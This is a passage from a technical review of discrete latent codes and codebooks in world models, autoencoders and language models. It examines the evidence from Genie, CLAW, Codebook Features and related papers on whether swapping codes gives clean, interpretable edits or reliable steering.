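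The 48 training videos showed archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. The model used five of the eight codes, and code 5 was the most common for all five activities. It was the main code in essentially every archery video, about 90% of bowling videos and about 70% of marching videos. Based on those percentages, knowing whether code 5 is a video's main code gives about 0.052 bits of information for telling archery from bowling and 0.169 bits for telling archery from marching. The published figures given earlier are lower, apparently because they use natural logarithms.

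The tiny p-values make the differences look more certain than they are. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated the 1,568 patches of each video as independent, though there were only about nine or ten videos per activity. If videos are counted instead of patches, archery and bowling differ by about one video. Even the marching difference, three videos in ten against none in ten, is far from significant, with a p-value of about 0.21 in Fisher's exact test.

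Liu reports a stability score of 100%, but this comes from running the same video through a fixed system 20 times, so the code could not have changed. Liu suggests checking instead whether different videos of the same activity get the same code. Archery and high jumping would both do very well on that test, even though they share a code. Consistency is weak evidence of what a code means unless the code is also absent from other kinds of input.

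Liu interprets the shared code as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents what the activities have in common, such as gravity and the way bodies move. Liu accepts that the code may also be shared partly because eight codes are too few to separate the activities. The set-up matters too, because an earlier version that averaged the patches in each frame used only 5% of its codebook and showed no significant difference between archery and bowling.

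### Why Dreamer's latents became discrete

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) built the best-known discrete world model by replacing the Gaussian latents of their Dreamer agent with 32 one-hot variables of 32 values each. Their aim was not to make the latents readable. The discrete version scored higher than the Gaussian one on 42 of 55 Atari games, lower on eight and about the same on five.

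Hafner and colleagues wrote that they did not know why one-hot latents helped their agent, and offered four hypotheses. The latents might make it easier to predict several distinct possible futures, suit sudden changes such as entering a new room, help the agent generalise because they are sparse, or be easier to train. None of these hypotheses requires a value to mean the same thing each time. Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, later found that the benefits of these latents seem to come from their being binary and sparse rather than from discreteness itself.

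Dreamer's design can make the meaning of its one-hot variables depend on earlier steps. The encoder computes them from the current image and a continuous memory of those steps, and the decoder receives both the variables and the memory. The same 32 values can therefore produce different images after different histories. Training also penalises information in the variables that the model couldn't predict from memory, which encourages the model to leave information in the memory where possible. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) deliberately makes a similar division in a successor to IRIS. The discrete codes represent the random part of each change, and the model combines them with continuous tokens to predict what happens next.

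Dreamer has moved away from one-hot latents. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), compresses video into continuous representations, and *CausalDreamer* (2026) follows its approach with latents that can take any value between −1 and 1. Other researchers still use one-hot latents. For example, *DreamFormer* (2026), a world model for robot arms, has 64 variables with 32 values each.

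## Whether swapping a code makes a clean edit

According to premise 4, swapping a code changes only what the person meant to change. The usual argument is that a decoder trained with a codebook only ever receives vectors from that codebook, so replacing one code with another gives it a vector it has handled before. The person only has to pick a code from a list. Editing a continuous latent requires finding a direction, such as the one that makes objects redder, and deciding how far to move along it. Too small a step may have no visible effect, and too large a step may take the latent outside the range the decoder learned to handle. The same reasoning would apply to codes inside language models and to a planner's learned rules.

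When a codebook collapses, some codes fall out of use early in training, so the decoder gets little or no training on them. Swapping in one of these codes can be as risky as taking a large step in a continuous latent space.

### Edits with no strength to set

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, made continuous edits to six kinds of autoencoder, including a VQ-VAE. They trained each kind three times on each of five image datasets. Then they set one latent entry at a time to values between −3 and 3 and measured how much the decoded image changed:

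$$\text{effect}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert D(z) - D(\tilde z_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $z$ is the original latent and $\tilde z_i$ is the latent with entry $i$ changed.

| Dataset | Standard VAE | VQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.231 | 0.166 |
| SmallNORB | 3.399 | 1.819 |
| MPI3D | 4.718 | 1.678 |
| CelebA | 15.863 | 2.274 |
| 3DShapes | 22.848 | 9.424 |

Roy and colleagues attribute the VQ-VAE's low numbers to quantisation, which snaps a changed latent back to the nearest code. In the three-code example from earlier, suppose the encoder produces (0.8, 0.3) and someone moves the first number from −3 to 3. The decoder receives only two different inputs, code 1 when the number is below 0.5 and code 2 when it is above.

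This makes the model robust, because small errors in the latent never reach the image. It also means tools built for continuous latents can give misleading results. Roy and colleagues also scored how localised each edit's effect was, and on dSprites the VQ-VAE scored over 200,000 and the continuous models about 0.19. The formula divides by a quantity that approaches zero when only a few pixels change, so the VQ-VAE scored highly because its edits did almost nothing.

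The VQ-VAE's effects were near zero on dSprites but 41% and 54% of the standard VAE's on 3DShapes and SmallNORB, although Roy and colleagues describe them as near zero on every dataset. The comparison also depends on scale. A standard VAE's penalty keeps most latent values between −3 and 3, but nothing fixes the scale of a VQ-VAE's encoder outputs, so the same sweep could be a large change for one model and a small one for the other. Swapping one codebook entry for another would test premise 4 directly, and Roy and colleagues propose this test for future work.

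Having no strength to set is only an advantage if one swap makes the whole edit. Fajtl, Argyriou and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Bernoulli Autoencoder*, stored each 64 × 64 photograph of a face as 1,500 bits, and adding glasses meant setting many of them at once. They took all the training faces with glasses and averaged each bit, counting it as 1 or −1, to get a value $p_i$. Then they edited a new face with this rule:

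$$b_i' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i > D \\ -1 & \text{if } p_i < -D \\ b_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper uses a threshold $D$ of 0.1, so the rule switches on every bit that is on in more than 55% of faces with glasses and switches off every bit that is on in fewer than 45%. A lower threshold changes more bits and makes a stronger edit, so the person editing can still tune the edit's strength.

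Fajtl and colleagues show example faces with added glasses and goatees, but the examples don't measure what else changed. There is some reason to expect side effects, because the rule doesn't use faces without the attribute for comparison. If a bit is on in 60% of all faces, the rule for adding glasses switches it on even if the bit is unrelated to glasses. Nearly everyone with a goatee is a man, so adding a goatee would probably also set bits that make a face look male.

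### Familiar values in new combinations

Training exposes the decoder to both values of every bit many times, but not to every combination of bits. When Fajtl and colleagues set each bit at random, with equal odds of 0 and 1, the images were sharp but their parts didn't fit together. Drawing bits with the same averages and pairwise correlations as the training codes gave much more realistic images. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 64.65 to 34.95 for faces and from 88.13 to 11.36 for handwritten digits. Unfamiliar combinations may not account for the whole gap, because setting bits with equal odds also ignores how often each bit is normally on. An edit changes fewer bits than a random draw does, but it can also produce an unfamiliar combination and an image whose parts don't fit together.

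Li, Mamouei and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions*, check for this problem before they trust an edit. Their model predicts a patient's risk of heart failure from British health records. It uses labelled concepts, which a doctor can change, and a few unlabelled binary codes, which sort patients into groups. Before changing a concept, they look at how common the new combination of concepts is within the patient's group. In a made-up example, about 220 patients in a group have neither condition A nor condition B, about 225 have only B, and about 10 have A. Adding B to a patient's record is a reasonable edit, but adding A gives the model a combination that is rare among similar patients.

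This kind of counting is an advantage of discrete codes, since hardly any two patients would have exactly the same continuous latent. But it needs a small number of codes, because with 1,500 bits almost every face would be the only member of its group. A plausible edit also shows only what the model would predict. Li and colleagues point out that frequent hospital admissions can help predict heart failure without causing it, so editing the number of admissions doesn't show what would happen if the patient went to hospital less often.

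### One of 64 changes to a program

Chen, Tarlow and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Improve Code Efficiency*, trained a model to suggest ways of making programs faster. Their data came from Google Code Jam, a competition in which many people solve the same programming problems. They paired slow solutions with similar ones that ran at least 1.2 times faster, which gave about 806,000 training pairs. An encoder $f$ turns the slow program $x$ and the fast program $y$ into vectors, and the model picks whichever of 64 codes is nearest to the difference between them:

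$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert e_j - (f(y) - f(x))\rVert$$

The decoder receives the slow program and code $e_k$ and learns to write the fast program. After training, a programmer can try each of the 64 codes on a new program without the encoder.

Chen and colleagues often found that a code made a single syntactic change, such as replacing a for-loop with a while-loop or adding a heap (a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest item). They give examples but don't count how many codes behaved this way. In one example, a code adds an early exit to a loop but also makes other changes, which they consider harmless because they don't affect what the program does. That may be good enough for a hint to a programmer, but a clean edit would leave the rest of the program unchanged.

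Chen and colleagues scored the quality and variety of the suggestions by comparing, for each of 100 test programs, the 64 programs that the codes produced with 64 random samples from an ordinary transformer. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity to known faster solutions was 0.760 with codes and 0.572 without, and variety was 0.807 with codes and 0.655 without. A model could do well on both scores even if the same code made different changes in different programs. Nobody could run the suggestions to time them, because Chen and colleagues had replaced all variable and function names with generic ones.

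The continuous version suffered from posterior collapse, in which the decoder learns to ignore the latent. It produced only one output per program, so a programmer had nothing to choose between. This is an advantage for the discrete model, but it doesn't show how clean the edits of a working continuous version would be. A version with codes but without the subtraction step failed to train, so quantisation alone wasn't sufficient.

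### Steering a generated world with eight codes

Genie, a model from Google DeepMind, generates video that a person can play like a game. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained it on 30,000 hours of video from two-dimensional platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed, so the model had to infer the actions. An encoder takes the frames so far and the next frame, and assigns one of eight codes, called latent actions. A decoder predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. One of eight codes carries at most three bits, far too little to describe a frame, so Bruce and colleagues expected the code to capture the most important change between frames.

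After training, the player, instead of the encoder, picks the code for each frame, a number from 0 to 7. Bruce and colleagues found that a new player couldn't know in advance what each code did, but its meaning stayed the same across starting images. They compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller. Their evidence for this consistency is a set of pictures. In one, a version trained on robot videos repeats the same code five times from three starting frames, and the arm moves in the same direction each time.

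They also measured how much the choice of code matters:

$$\Delta_t\text{PSNR} = \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat x_t) - \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat x_t')$$

Genie tests whether its codes affect the video by comparing two predictions of a frame, one made with the encoder's codes and one with random codes. Each prediction is scored by its PSNR, a measure in decibels of how close it is to the real frame. Predictions with the encoder's codes scored about 2 decibels higher, so the codes do affect the video. But the comparison doesn't test whether a code has the same effect in every scene, because a code that meant "jump" in one scene and "left" in another could score just as well.

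A test in CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in the training data, is much better evidence. Bruce and colleagues used the encoder to label videos of expert play with codes and trained a second network to predict the expert's next code. They then translated the codes into buttons using a small number of examples with known button presses. With 200 examples, the network solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions. The translation doesn't depend on the current frame, so the codes must have kept roughly the same meaning across scenes. The test covers only one game, and it doesn't measure whether changing a code also alters parts of the generated scene that should stay the same.

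Genie's latent actions and Chen and colleagues' program edits work as controls because the decoder already has the original, which is the earlier frames in Genie and the slow program in Chen and colleagues' work. The code only has to describe a change, so choosing a code amounts to choosing an edit. The codes in an ordinary VQ-VAE have to describe the image itself, which makes them much harder to use as controls.

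### Why image patches make poor handles

Suppose someone wants to turn a red ball blue in an image that a VQ-VAE has stored as a 32 × 32 grid of codes. If the image is 128 pixels wide, each code corresponds to a patch of about 4 × 4 pixels, and a ball 40 pixels wide touches about 100 patches. The codes describe local patterns, such as plain red, a red edge against grass, or a highlight, and none stands for "ball" or "red" as a whole. Each pattern needs a different replacement, and a codebook of 512 entries may have no blue version of a particular edge. Trying every combination would mean testing about $512^{100}$, or $2^{900}$, possibilities.

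Changing one code can also affect the area around its patch, because the decoder usually combines neighbouring codes. Moving the ball is harder, since the person has to fill in the background where it was and redraw its edges in the new position. Wu and colleagues' object codes, described earlier, avoid most of these problems because one code can set the colour of a whole object. However, changing the size code also moved the object.

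Genie contains both kinds of code. It has eight action codes, and it stores each frame as about 900 patch codes, one for each 4 × 4 patch, chosen from a list of 1,024. A player moves the character by choosing an action code, and the model generates the patch codes. Bruce and colleagues also gave the action encoder the patch codes instead of the original pixels. The control score fell from 1.91 to 1.33 on platform games and from 2.07 to 1.65 on robot videos. They suspect that turning the frames into codes lost some information about movement.

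*VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to edit patch-based images without anyone choosing codes. The method combines VQGAN, an image model with a codebook, and CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The user supplies an image and describes the result they want. The program computes how each number in the image's latent grid affects the CLIP score, then adjusts the whole grid slightly to improve the score. It repeats this 400 times, which took almost four minutes on a consumer graphics card.

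This method uses a direction and a step size at every step, although according to the substitution argument, a person editing with codes wouldn't need either. The method searches over the continuous vectors before the model matches them to the codebook. An earlier version that searched over the codes themselves was slower and tended to produce muddier images.

The grid makes it easy to control where an edit happens, since the program can leave any part of it unchanged. Crowson and colleagues also show their method turning a bus red without recolouring the whole picture, whereas an earlier editing method recoloured all of it. However, their edits are selected examples, and the human ratings they collected were for images generated from scratch.

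### Discrete and continuous actions compared

Researchers have built both discrete and continuous latent actions, so the two can be compared more directly. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) describes the choice between them as debated and cites a 2025 finding that larger continuous latents predict real actions better and lead to better policies. *SLAC* (2025), which trains robots partly in simulation, supports both kinds but uses discrete actions. Its stated reason is that they form a compact set of distinguishable behaviours, which does not show that they work better than continuous ones.

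In *DisCo*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report better results with discrete than with continuous controls for moving a camera through generated video. They defined 27 actions by hand, combining nine movements (standing still or going in one of eight directions) with three turns (left, right or none). To score a model, they estimated the camera's path from the video, converted it into the same 27 actions and counted exact matches with the commands. DisCo matched 63.3% of the commands, another model with discrete actions matched 58.8%, and four models with continuous controls matched between 27.4% and 57.3%.

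The scoring somewhat favours DisCo, because DisCo trained on the same 27 actions that the test counts. A continuous model gets no credit for turning by exactly the angle requested. The models also differ in their underlying video generators as well as their controls. DisCo's 27 actions don't let a user tilt the camera, raise it or say how far it should turn.

*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for continuous actions. Its model learns actions from unlabelled video, as Genie does, but without a codebook, so the encoder could simply copy the next frame into the latent. To prevent this, *CLAW* adds a second task, predicting the next frame from the latent action alone. It reverses the training signal from this task before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to leave out information that would help with the prediction.

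They compared CLAW with LAPO, an earlier method with vector-quantised actions. One of their measures, leakage, takes a latent action from one scene and applies it in another where the same real action occurred. A score near 0 means that it predicts the result equally well in both scenes, and a score of 1 is what a copy of the next frame would get. These are averages over Crafter and three platform games:

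| Measure | LAPO, discrete | CLAW without the second task's signal, continuous | CLAW, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at reaching a goal by planning | 51.7% | 31.3% | 62.1% |
| Effect of the action on the video (ΔPSNR) | 6.3 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Leakage | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

CLAW's continuous actions transferred to new scenes better than LAPO's codes did, so quantisation didn't guarantee that an action would have the same effect everywhere. But CLAW needed the reversed signal to achieve this. Without it, the continuous model planned much worse than the discrete one, and its leakage was low only because its predictions made little use of the action. A codebook limits copying without needing a reversed signal. LAPO also had a slightly larger effect on the video than CLAW in Crafter, at 9.1 against 8.3.

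Tests on a real robot arm support the same conclusion. Ayalew and colleagues used latent actions to prepare a robot for two tasks, pushing a packet of ramen and putting a bottle in the right bin, and scored its progress from 0 to 1. LAPA, a discrete method, scored 0.73 on the first task and 0.83 on the second. Two continuous methods scored lower, at 0.50 and 0.80 for one and 0.48 and 0.53 for the other, but a third, CLAW, scored highest, at 0.85 and 0.88. With only 20 trials per task, the smaller gaps mean little, but the continuous methods differed more from each other than the best of them did from LAPA. How a method keeps irrelevant information out of its actions seems to matter more than whether the actions are discrete.

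CLAW also suggests that a person could edit continuous latents from a menu. To turn a continuous latent into a real action, Ayalew and colleagues look up the most similar latent in a small set of labelled examples. A person could save the latents of those examples and choose among them, as a Genie player chooses among eight codes. The saved latents come from real video, so they are like those the model was trained on, and the person doesn't have to set a direction or strength. The main difference is that someone has to assemble this menu, whereas training a discrete model produces one automatically.

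## Discrete codes inside language models

A language model reads and writes discrete tokens, even when it reasons step by step in words, but its internal computation is continuous. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) retrained language models so that some of their parts could pass on only sums of codes. Because the retrained model itself computes with these codes, researchers can directly test what a code does by swapping it for another. The retrained models usually predict text less well.

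### How the codes fit into a transformer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block (a small network) processes each token separately. The heads and the block add their outputs to the running vector. Tamkin and colleagues put a separate codebook on the output of each attention head, each MLP block, or both.

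A codebook compares an output $a$ with every code $c_i$ by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}$$

It then takes the set $S$ of the $k$ most similar codes and passes on their sum:

$$\mathcal{C}(a) = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and $k = 2$. The activation (0.8, 0.3) has cosine similarities of 0.94, 0.35 and 0.91 with these codes, so the codebook picks the first and third and outputs their sum, (2, 1). The activation (8, 3) gives the same output because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the activation's length.

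Tamkin and colleagues argue that codes are easier to interpret than continuous features because a code is either in the sum or not, while a feature strength of 0.52 could mean that a concept is weakly present or that the model is unsure about it. They also worry that weak activations can hide information, a concern they trace to earlier work at Anthropic. According to the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a new activation function raised the share of MLP neurons that a person could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, but it may have hidden other features.

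The residual stream has no codebook of its own. If the attention heads and the MLP blocks both have codebooks, every update to the stream is a sum of codes. If only the heads have them, the MLP blocks still write continuous vectors into the stream, and information can bypass the codes. The language models that Tamkin and colleagues steered had codebooks only on the heads.

They started from models that had already been trained and fine-tuned them with two losses:

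$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(a), \text{sg}(a)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

The first term is the ordinary language-model loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token $x_i$ a low probability. The second is the mean squared difference between a codebook's output and its input. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this second term the code vectors could keep growing during training. Because of the stop-gradient, the term moves the codes towards the activations without changing the rest of the model. A straight-through estimator passes gradients through the choice of codes, as in the VQ-VAE.

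Each codebook usually has 10,000 codes. Choosing eight of them takes about 91 bits, while one head's output in the 410-million-parameter model is 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits at 16-bit precision. This is a tight limit for a single head, but the model has 24 layers of 16 heads, so its 384 codebooks can together pass on about 35,000 bits per token. A complete dictionary would require labeling up to 3.84 million codes.

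### A language with 100 known states

Tamkin and colleagues built an artificial language to check codes against a known answer. They generated it with a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The machine had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and could move from each state to ten others with equal probability. They trained the model only on strings of digits, such as 180039 for the states 18, 00 and 39, and it had to learn which moves were possible. Picking the next state at random would give a valid move 10% of the time.

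They trained small four-layer transformers on this language, with these results:

| Codebooks on | Active codes per codebook | Next-digit accuracy | Valid moves in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
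| Heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Next-digit accuracy shows little of the damage, because the machine picks its next state at random and even a perfect model would often be wrong. The last column shows that the strictest model made an invalid move more than a third of the time. Tamkin and colleagues analysed this model closely, and their cleanest results come from it. Allowing 128 active codes almost restored its performance, but interpreting 128 codes at once is much harder than interpreting one.

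In the strictest model, many codes each stood for a single state. Code 2543 in one MLP block, for example, fired on the 0 of state 40. Tamkin and colleagues treated each of these codes as a detector for its state and measured its precision, the share of its activations in which the state was present. The codes averaged 97.1% precision. The best single neuron for each state, with a threshold set to catch the same share of cases as the code, averaged 70.5%.

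Some codes were more specific, firing on a particular digit after a particular state. There were 686 such combinations and, by the researchers' count, only 128 neurons in each MLP layer, too few for every combination to have its own. The codes separated features that overlapped in the neurons. But single neurons are a weak baseline. The researchers knew the true states and could have used them to search the original model's activations for one direction per state. Those directions might have been as precise as the codes.

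They also tested whether the model used the codes. While it was processing one state, they replaced the active code with another state's code and compared the model's next-digit probabilities with those it would normally give after that other state. Swapping the codes in the MLP blocks moved the predictions almost entirely to the new state, on average over 500 random swaps. Swapping codes specific to both a state and a digit made the predictions nearly identical to the target's.

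This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, that swapping a code changes only what the person meant to change, but it has two limits. First, swapping the code in a single MLP block, or the codes in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect, so the person editing needs to know the right code in several places. Second, the edit had little else to disturb, because only the current state and the position within it matter in this language.

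The codes also became less specific in later layers, where several states often shared one. States that shared a code tended to lead to similar predictions, which suggests that these layers were predicting what comes next rather than identifying the state. A shared code still has a meaning, but it is harder to put into words than "state 40". Other codes followed no pattern the researchers could find. Only 11 to 1,027 of the 10,000 codes in each MLP codebook were active after training. Starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate, so the unused ones seem to have helped during training.

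### Steering real text

For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues retrained a one-layer model on children's stories and a 24-layer model on Wikipedia articles. The larger model, with 410 million parameters and eight active codes per attention head, had a loss of 2.74, compared with 2.41 for the same model fine-tuned without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored 2.72, so the codes reduced performance about as much as removing 60% of the parameters. Increasing the active codes from 8 to 64 lowered the loss to 2.55. The codebooks also slowed the model from 14.8 tokens per second to 4.6, or to 7.2 with a fast search method.

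Discrete codes harmed performance less in the children's-story model. With eight active codes per head, its loss was 1.66, compared with 1.57 after ordinary fine-tuning. A version with 100 active codes on its MLP block matched the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

Many codes in both models had recognisable themes. One fired on months that follow a preposition, another on names beginning with B, and another on square miles and square metres. The word that triggered a code didn't always express its theme. A code for fighting fired on "the" in one story but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the model stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later. Someone who looked only at the triggering words could easily miss what such a code represents.

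To compare codes with neurons, the researchers picked codes that seemed to have simple meanings and wrote a search pattern for each, such as one that matches years beginning with 2. They then checked how precisely the code and the best neuron matched the pattern. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher. Choosing codes that looked interpretable and writing patterns to fit them favours the codes. The researchers acknowledge a possible bias but think that searching every neuron for the best match reduces it. The search gives the neurons a good chance of matching patterns written for codes, but it can't show how many neurons would have done well on patterns written for neurons, or how many of the other codes had no clear meaning.

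Tamkin and colleagues found that a few codes fired extremely often and many hardly ever fired. In Quirke and colleagues' binary autoencoders, the most frequent features were the hardest to interpret. Selected examples can't rule out the same problem in a codebook.

The steering test began with codes that fired on more than half of the tokens in some passage, since these might represent its topic. The researchers read other passages in which the codes fired and kept those with a consistent topic. While the model was writing, they activated these codes at every token in one of two ways. They either gave each topic code the place of the least similar active code in its head, or filled all eight places in the head with copies of one topic code. A program then counted texts that contained words related to the topic:

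| Topic | Without steering | One place per topic code | All eight places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The 18 topic codes for football were in only eight of the model's 384 heads, so editing a small part of the model had a large effect. This is good evidence that these codes influence what the model writes about. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition, so 95% would be 38 texts.

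A person steering with codes still has to choose a strength, though in whole steps. Filling all eight places adds the same vector eight times and removes everything else the head would have contributed. In the table, this doubled the success rate for football compared with the gentler edit. Tamkin and colleagues, however, say that their method spares people from trying out different strengths, as they would with a steering vector (a direction added to the activations).

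The test also measures only whether the intended topic appeared, not whether the edit left the rest of the text unchanged. It detects topics using word lists that can be very loose. Any text with the word "game" counted as being about video games, and "league" or "trophy" was enough for football. In one example, the prompt "The war was fought" led to a passage about an American football team, so the new topic had replaced the old one. The researchers describe the steered children's stories as often incoherent, though largely grammatical. They didn't compare codes with steering vectors, sparse autoencoders or a prompt that asks for the topic. Prompting did best in Bhalla and colleagues' later tests of continuous features.

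### Codebooks fitted to a finished model

As Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, retraining a model with codebooks means interpreting a new network instead of the original. Other researchers fit a codebook to the activations of an unchanged model, as Liu did with V-JEPA 2. This doesn't affect the model's performance, and any findings apply to the model that people use.

A codebook that only describes a finished model lacks the guarantee that a bottleneck provides. In the three-code example near the start, the decoder received only (1, 0) for an activation of (0.8, 0.3). With a descriptive codebook, the next layer still receives (0.8, 0.3), so a list of 400 codes doesn't limit what the model can pass on.

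Swapping codes also stops being an edit, since the model never reads them. To test a code, researchers have to turn it back into a change to a continuous vector. A common way is to remove the code's direction $v$ from an activation $x$:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

For $x = (0.8, 0.3)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the result is (0, 0.3), which isn't one of the three codes and may not resemble any activation the model normally produces.

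Tamkin and colleagues measured how much information a codebook of this kind can lose. In one version of their experiment, they kept the model frozen, trained the codebooks only to reproduce its activations, and then ran the model on the reproduced activations. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 28%, compared with 46% when the model had been retrained to work with the codes and 51% without codes. On the state machine, 43% of moves were valid, compared with 96% after retraining. Codes can therefore group activations sensibly and still leave out much of the information that later layers use.

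In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) fitted a codebook between two layers. Their system assigns each word one of 400 codes based on its activations in a lower layer, then uses the codes to predict the activations a few layers higher. They reasoned that neighbouring layers contain many of the same features, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and that a single code can replace the duplicates. They applied the system to four language models classifying film reviews, online comments and news stories.

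Most of their evidence concerns whether codes track these classes. Label purity is the share of a code's words that come from its most common class. If 69 of a code's 100 words come from positive reviews, its purity is 0.69. Average purity ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 for the two-class tasks, where random assignment would give 0.50, and from 0.35 to 0.47 for the four news topics, where it would give 0.25. The codes therefore carry information about the class, but a typical code also contains many words from other classes. In one of the more striking examples, a model gave the word "entertainment" a code dominated by negative reviews when the film was bad and one dominated by positive reviews when it was good.

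Garg and colleagues also compared pairs of texts with similar vocabulary. In RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned for each task, two texts of the same class had 2.1 to 7.6 times as much overlap in their codes as two texts of different classes. In the other three models, the ratio was only 1.05 to 1.55. They attribute RoBERTa's high ratios to its fine-tuning, but they had fine-tuned BERT for the same tasks and its ratios were only 1.28 to 1.55, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

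Neither measure shows what a code means. If each code in a codebook meant either "positive review" or "negative review", the codebook would have perfect purity, but a person would learn nothing from it beyond the model's answer.

A small human study came closer to testing whether people can use the codes. For each of 19 film reviews, 14 people saw a cloud of words that shared a code with the most influential word in the review. They guessed, without seeing the review, whether the model had classified it as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's label 78% of the time, compared with 54% when the words came from a clustering method, and they also agreed with each other much more often. Because they agreed so often, most of the errors probably came from about four reviews that nearly everyone got wrong. The study didn't include sparse autoencoders, and people can choose between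 two options without understanding a code precisely.

When Garg and colleagues removed a code's direction from RoBERTa's representation of a film review, a classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 6%. They present this 93% drop as evidence that the code matters. But a two-way classifier with no information about the class would still be right about 50% of the time, so the edit did more than delete a concept. It reversed most of the classifier's answers. Removing a different code's direction lowered accuracy only to 62%, so the larger drop was specific to the right code. The classifier was trained separately on RoBERTa's representations, so the test doesn't show how the language model itself would have responded. In the much larger LLaMA-2-7B, removing codes lowered accuracy by only 2% to 13%.

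Their codes don't contain everything the system uses, either. The part that predicts the higher layer also receives the unquantised activations. In seven of nine comparisons, removing a code had more effect with this bypass than without it. Garg and colleagues think the bypass handles low-level detail, so the codes can represent concepts. That may make the codes more useful as labels, but it also means they describe less of what the system uses.

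*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook to reduce the memory needed to find concepts in language models. Researchers already find concepts by clustering activations. Hierarchical clustering tends to give the most coherent groups, but it compares every pair of tokens. It used 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and failed beyond that. For 500,000 tokens, a codebook fitted to the model's last layer needed 2.5 gigabytes, while K-means, a simpler clustering method, needed 17.5. The codebook took nine minutes and K-means took seven.

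The codes were about as good as the clusters. Yu and colleagues removed the direction of the concept assigned to the model's final representation and measured how much the model's confidence changed. For RoBERTa on news stories, the changes were 0.726 with codes, 0.718 with K-means and 0.722 with hierarchical clustering. The codes' clearest gains came on two larger models, LLaMA and Qwen. On toxic comments, for example, LLaMA's confidence changed by 0.123 with codes and 0.080 with hierarchical clustering. Many of the codes had specific themes, such as baseball players or English football clubs. These results are a good reason to use vector quantisation as a clustering method, but they provide little evidence about whether models with discrete latents are easier to understand, since the models tested were entirely continuous.

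Yu and colleagues also compared their codes with a sparse autoencoder. On all three tasks, removing a concept changed Qwen's confidence more when they used codes. On film reviews, the change was 0.296 with codes and 0.058 with the autoencoder. They don't treat the autoencoder as a direct competitor because of how they set up the comparison. They used only its strongest feature for each token, although it describes an activation as a sum of many features. They then removed the average activation of the tokens that shared this feature instead of the feature's own direction. The codebook had also learned from the task's own texts, while the autoencoder was ready-made.

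### Sparse models with continuous strengths

If the benefits of Codebook Features come from having few active units, a model could get them without discrete codes. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) builds the TopK step from sparse autoencoders into transformers. Most layers keep only 64 of their 1,024 or 2,048 activations, and the kept activations have continuous values. The last two layers stay dense, and the restriction is introduced gradually during training.

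Like Codebook Features, this design avoids an ambiguity in sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, either the model doesn't represent the bridge separately or the autoencoder failed to find the feature. Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also learn different features. In a TopK model the sparse units are part of the model itself, so researchers can follow one unit through training. Takahashi and colleagues traced a neuron that responded to the word "work", at first only in the early layers and later in training in almost all of them.

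On average, a neuron in the TopK models responded to a narrower range of words than one in an ordinary transformer. This follows partly from the design, because a neuron that is zero for most tokens can't respond to a wide range of them. The ordinary model was also at a disadvantage because Takahashi and colleagues measured individual entries of its residual stream. As with word embeddings, nothing ties the stream's features to those entries.

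Steering worked with single neurons in some examples. Adding a constant to the "work" neuron produced a story about engines and a power plant, and a "history" neuron produced one about Romans and Greeks. The "number" neuron mostly produced strings of number words. Takahashi and colleagues give examples without success rates. Someone also has to choose the constant, which worked best between 5 and 30.

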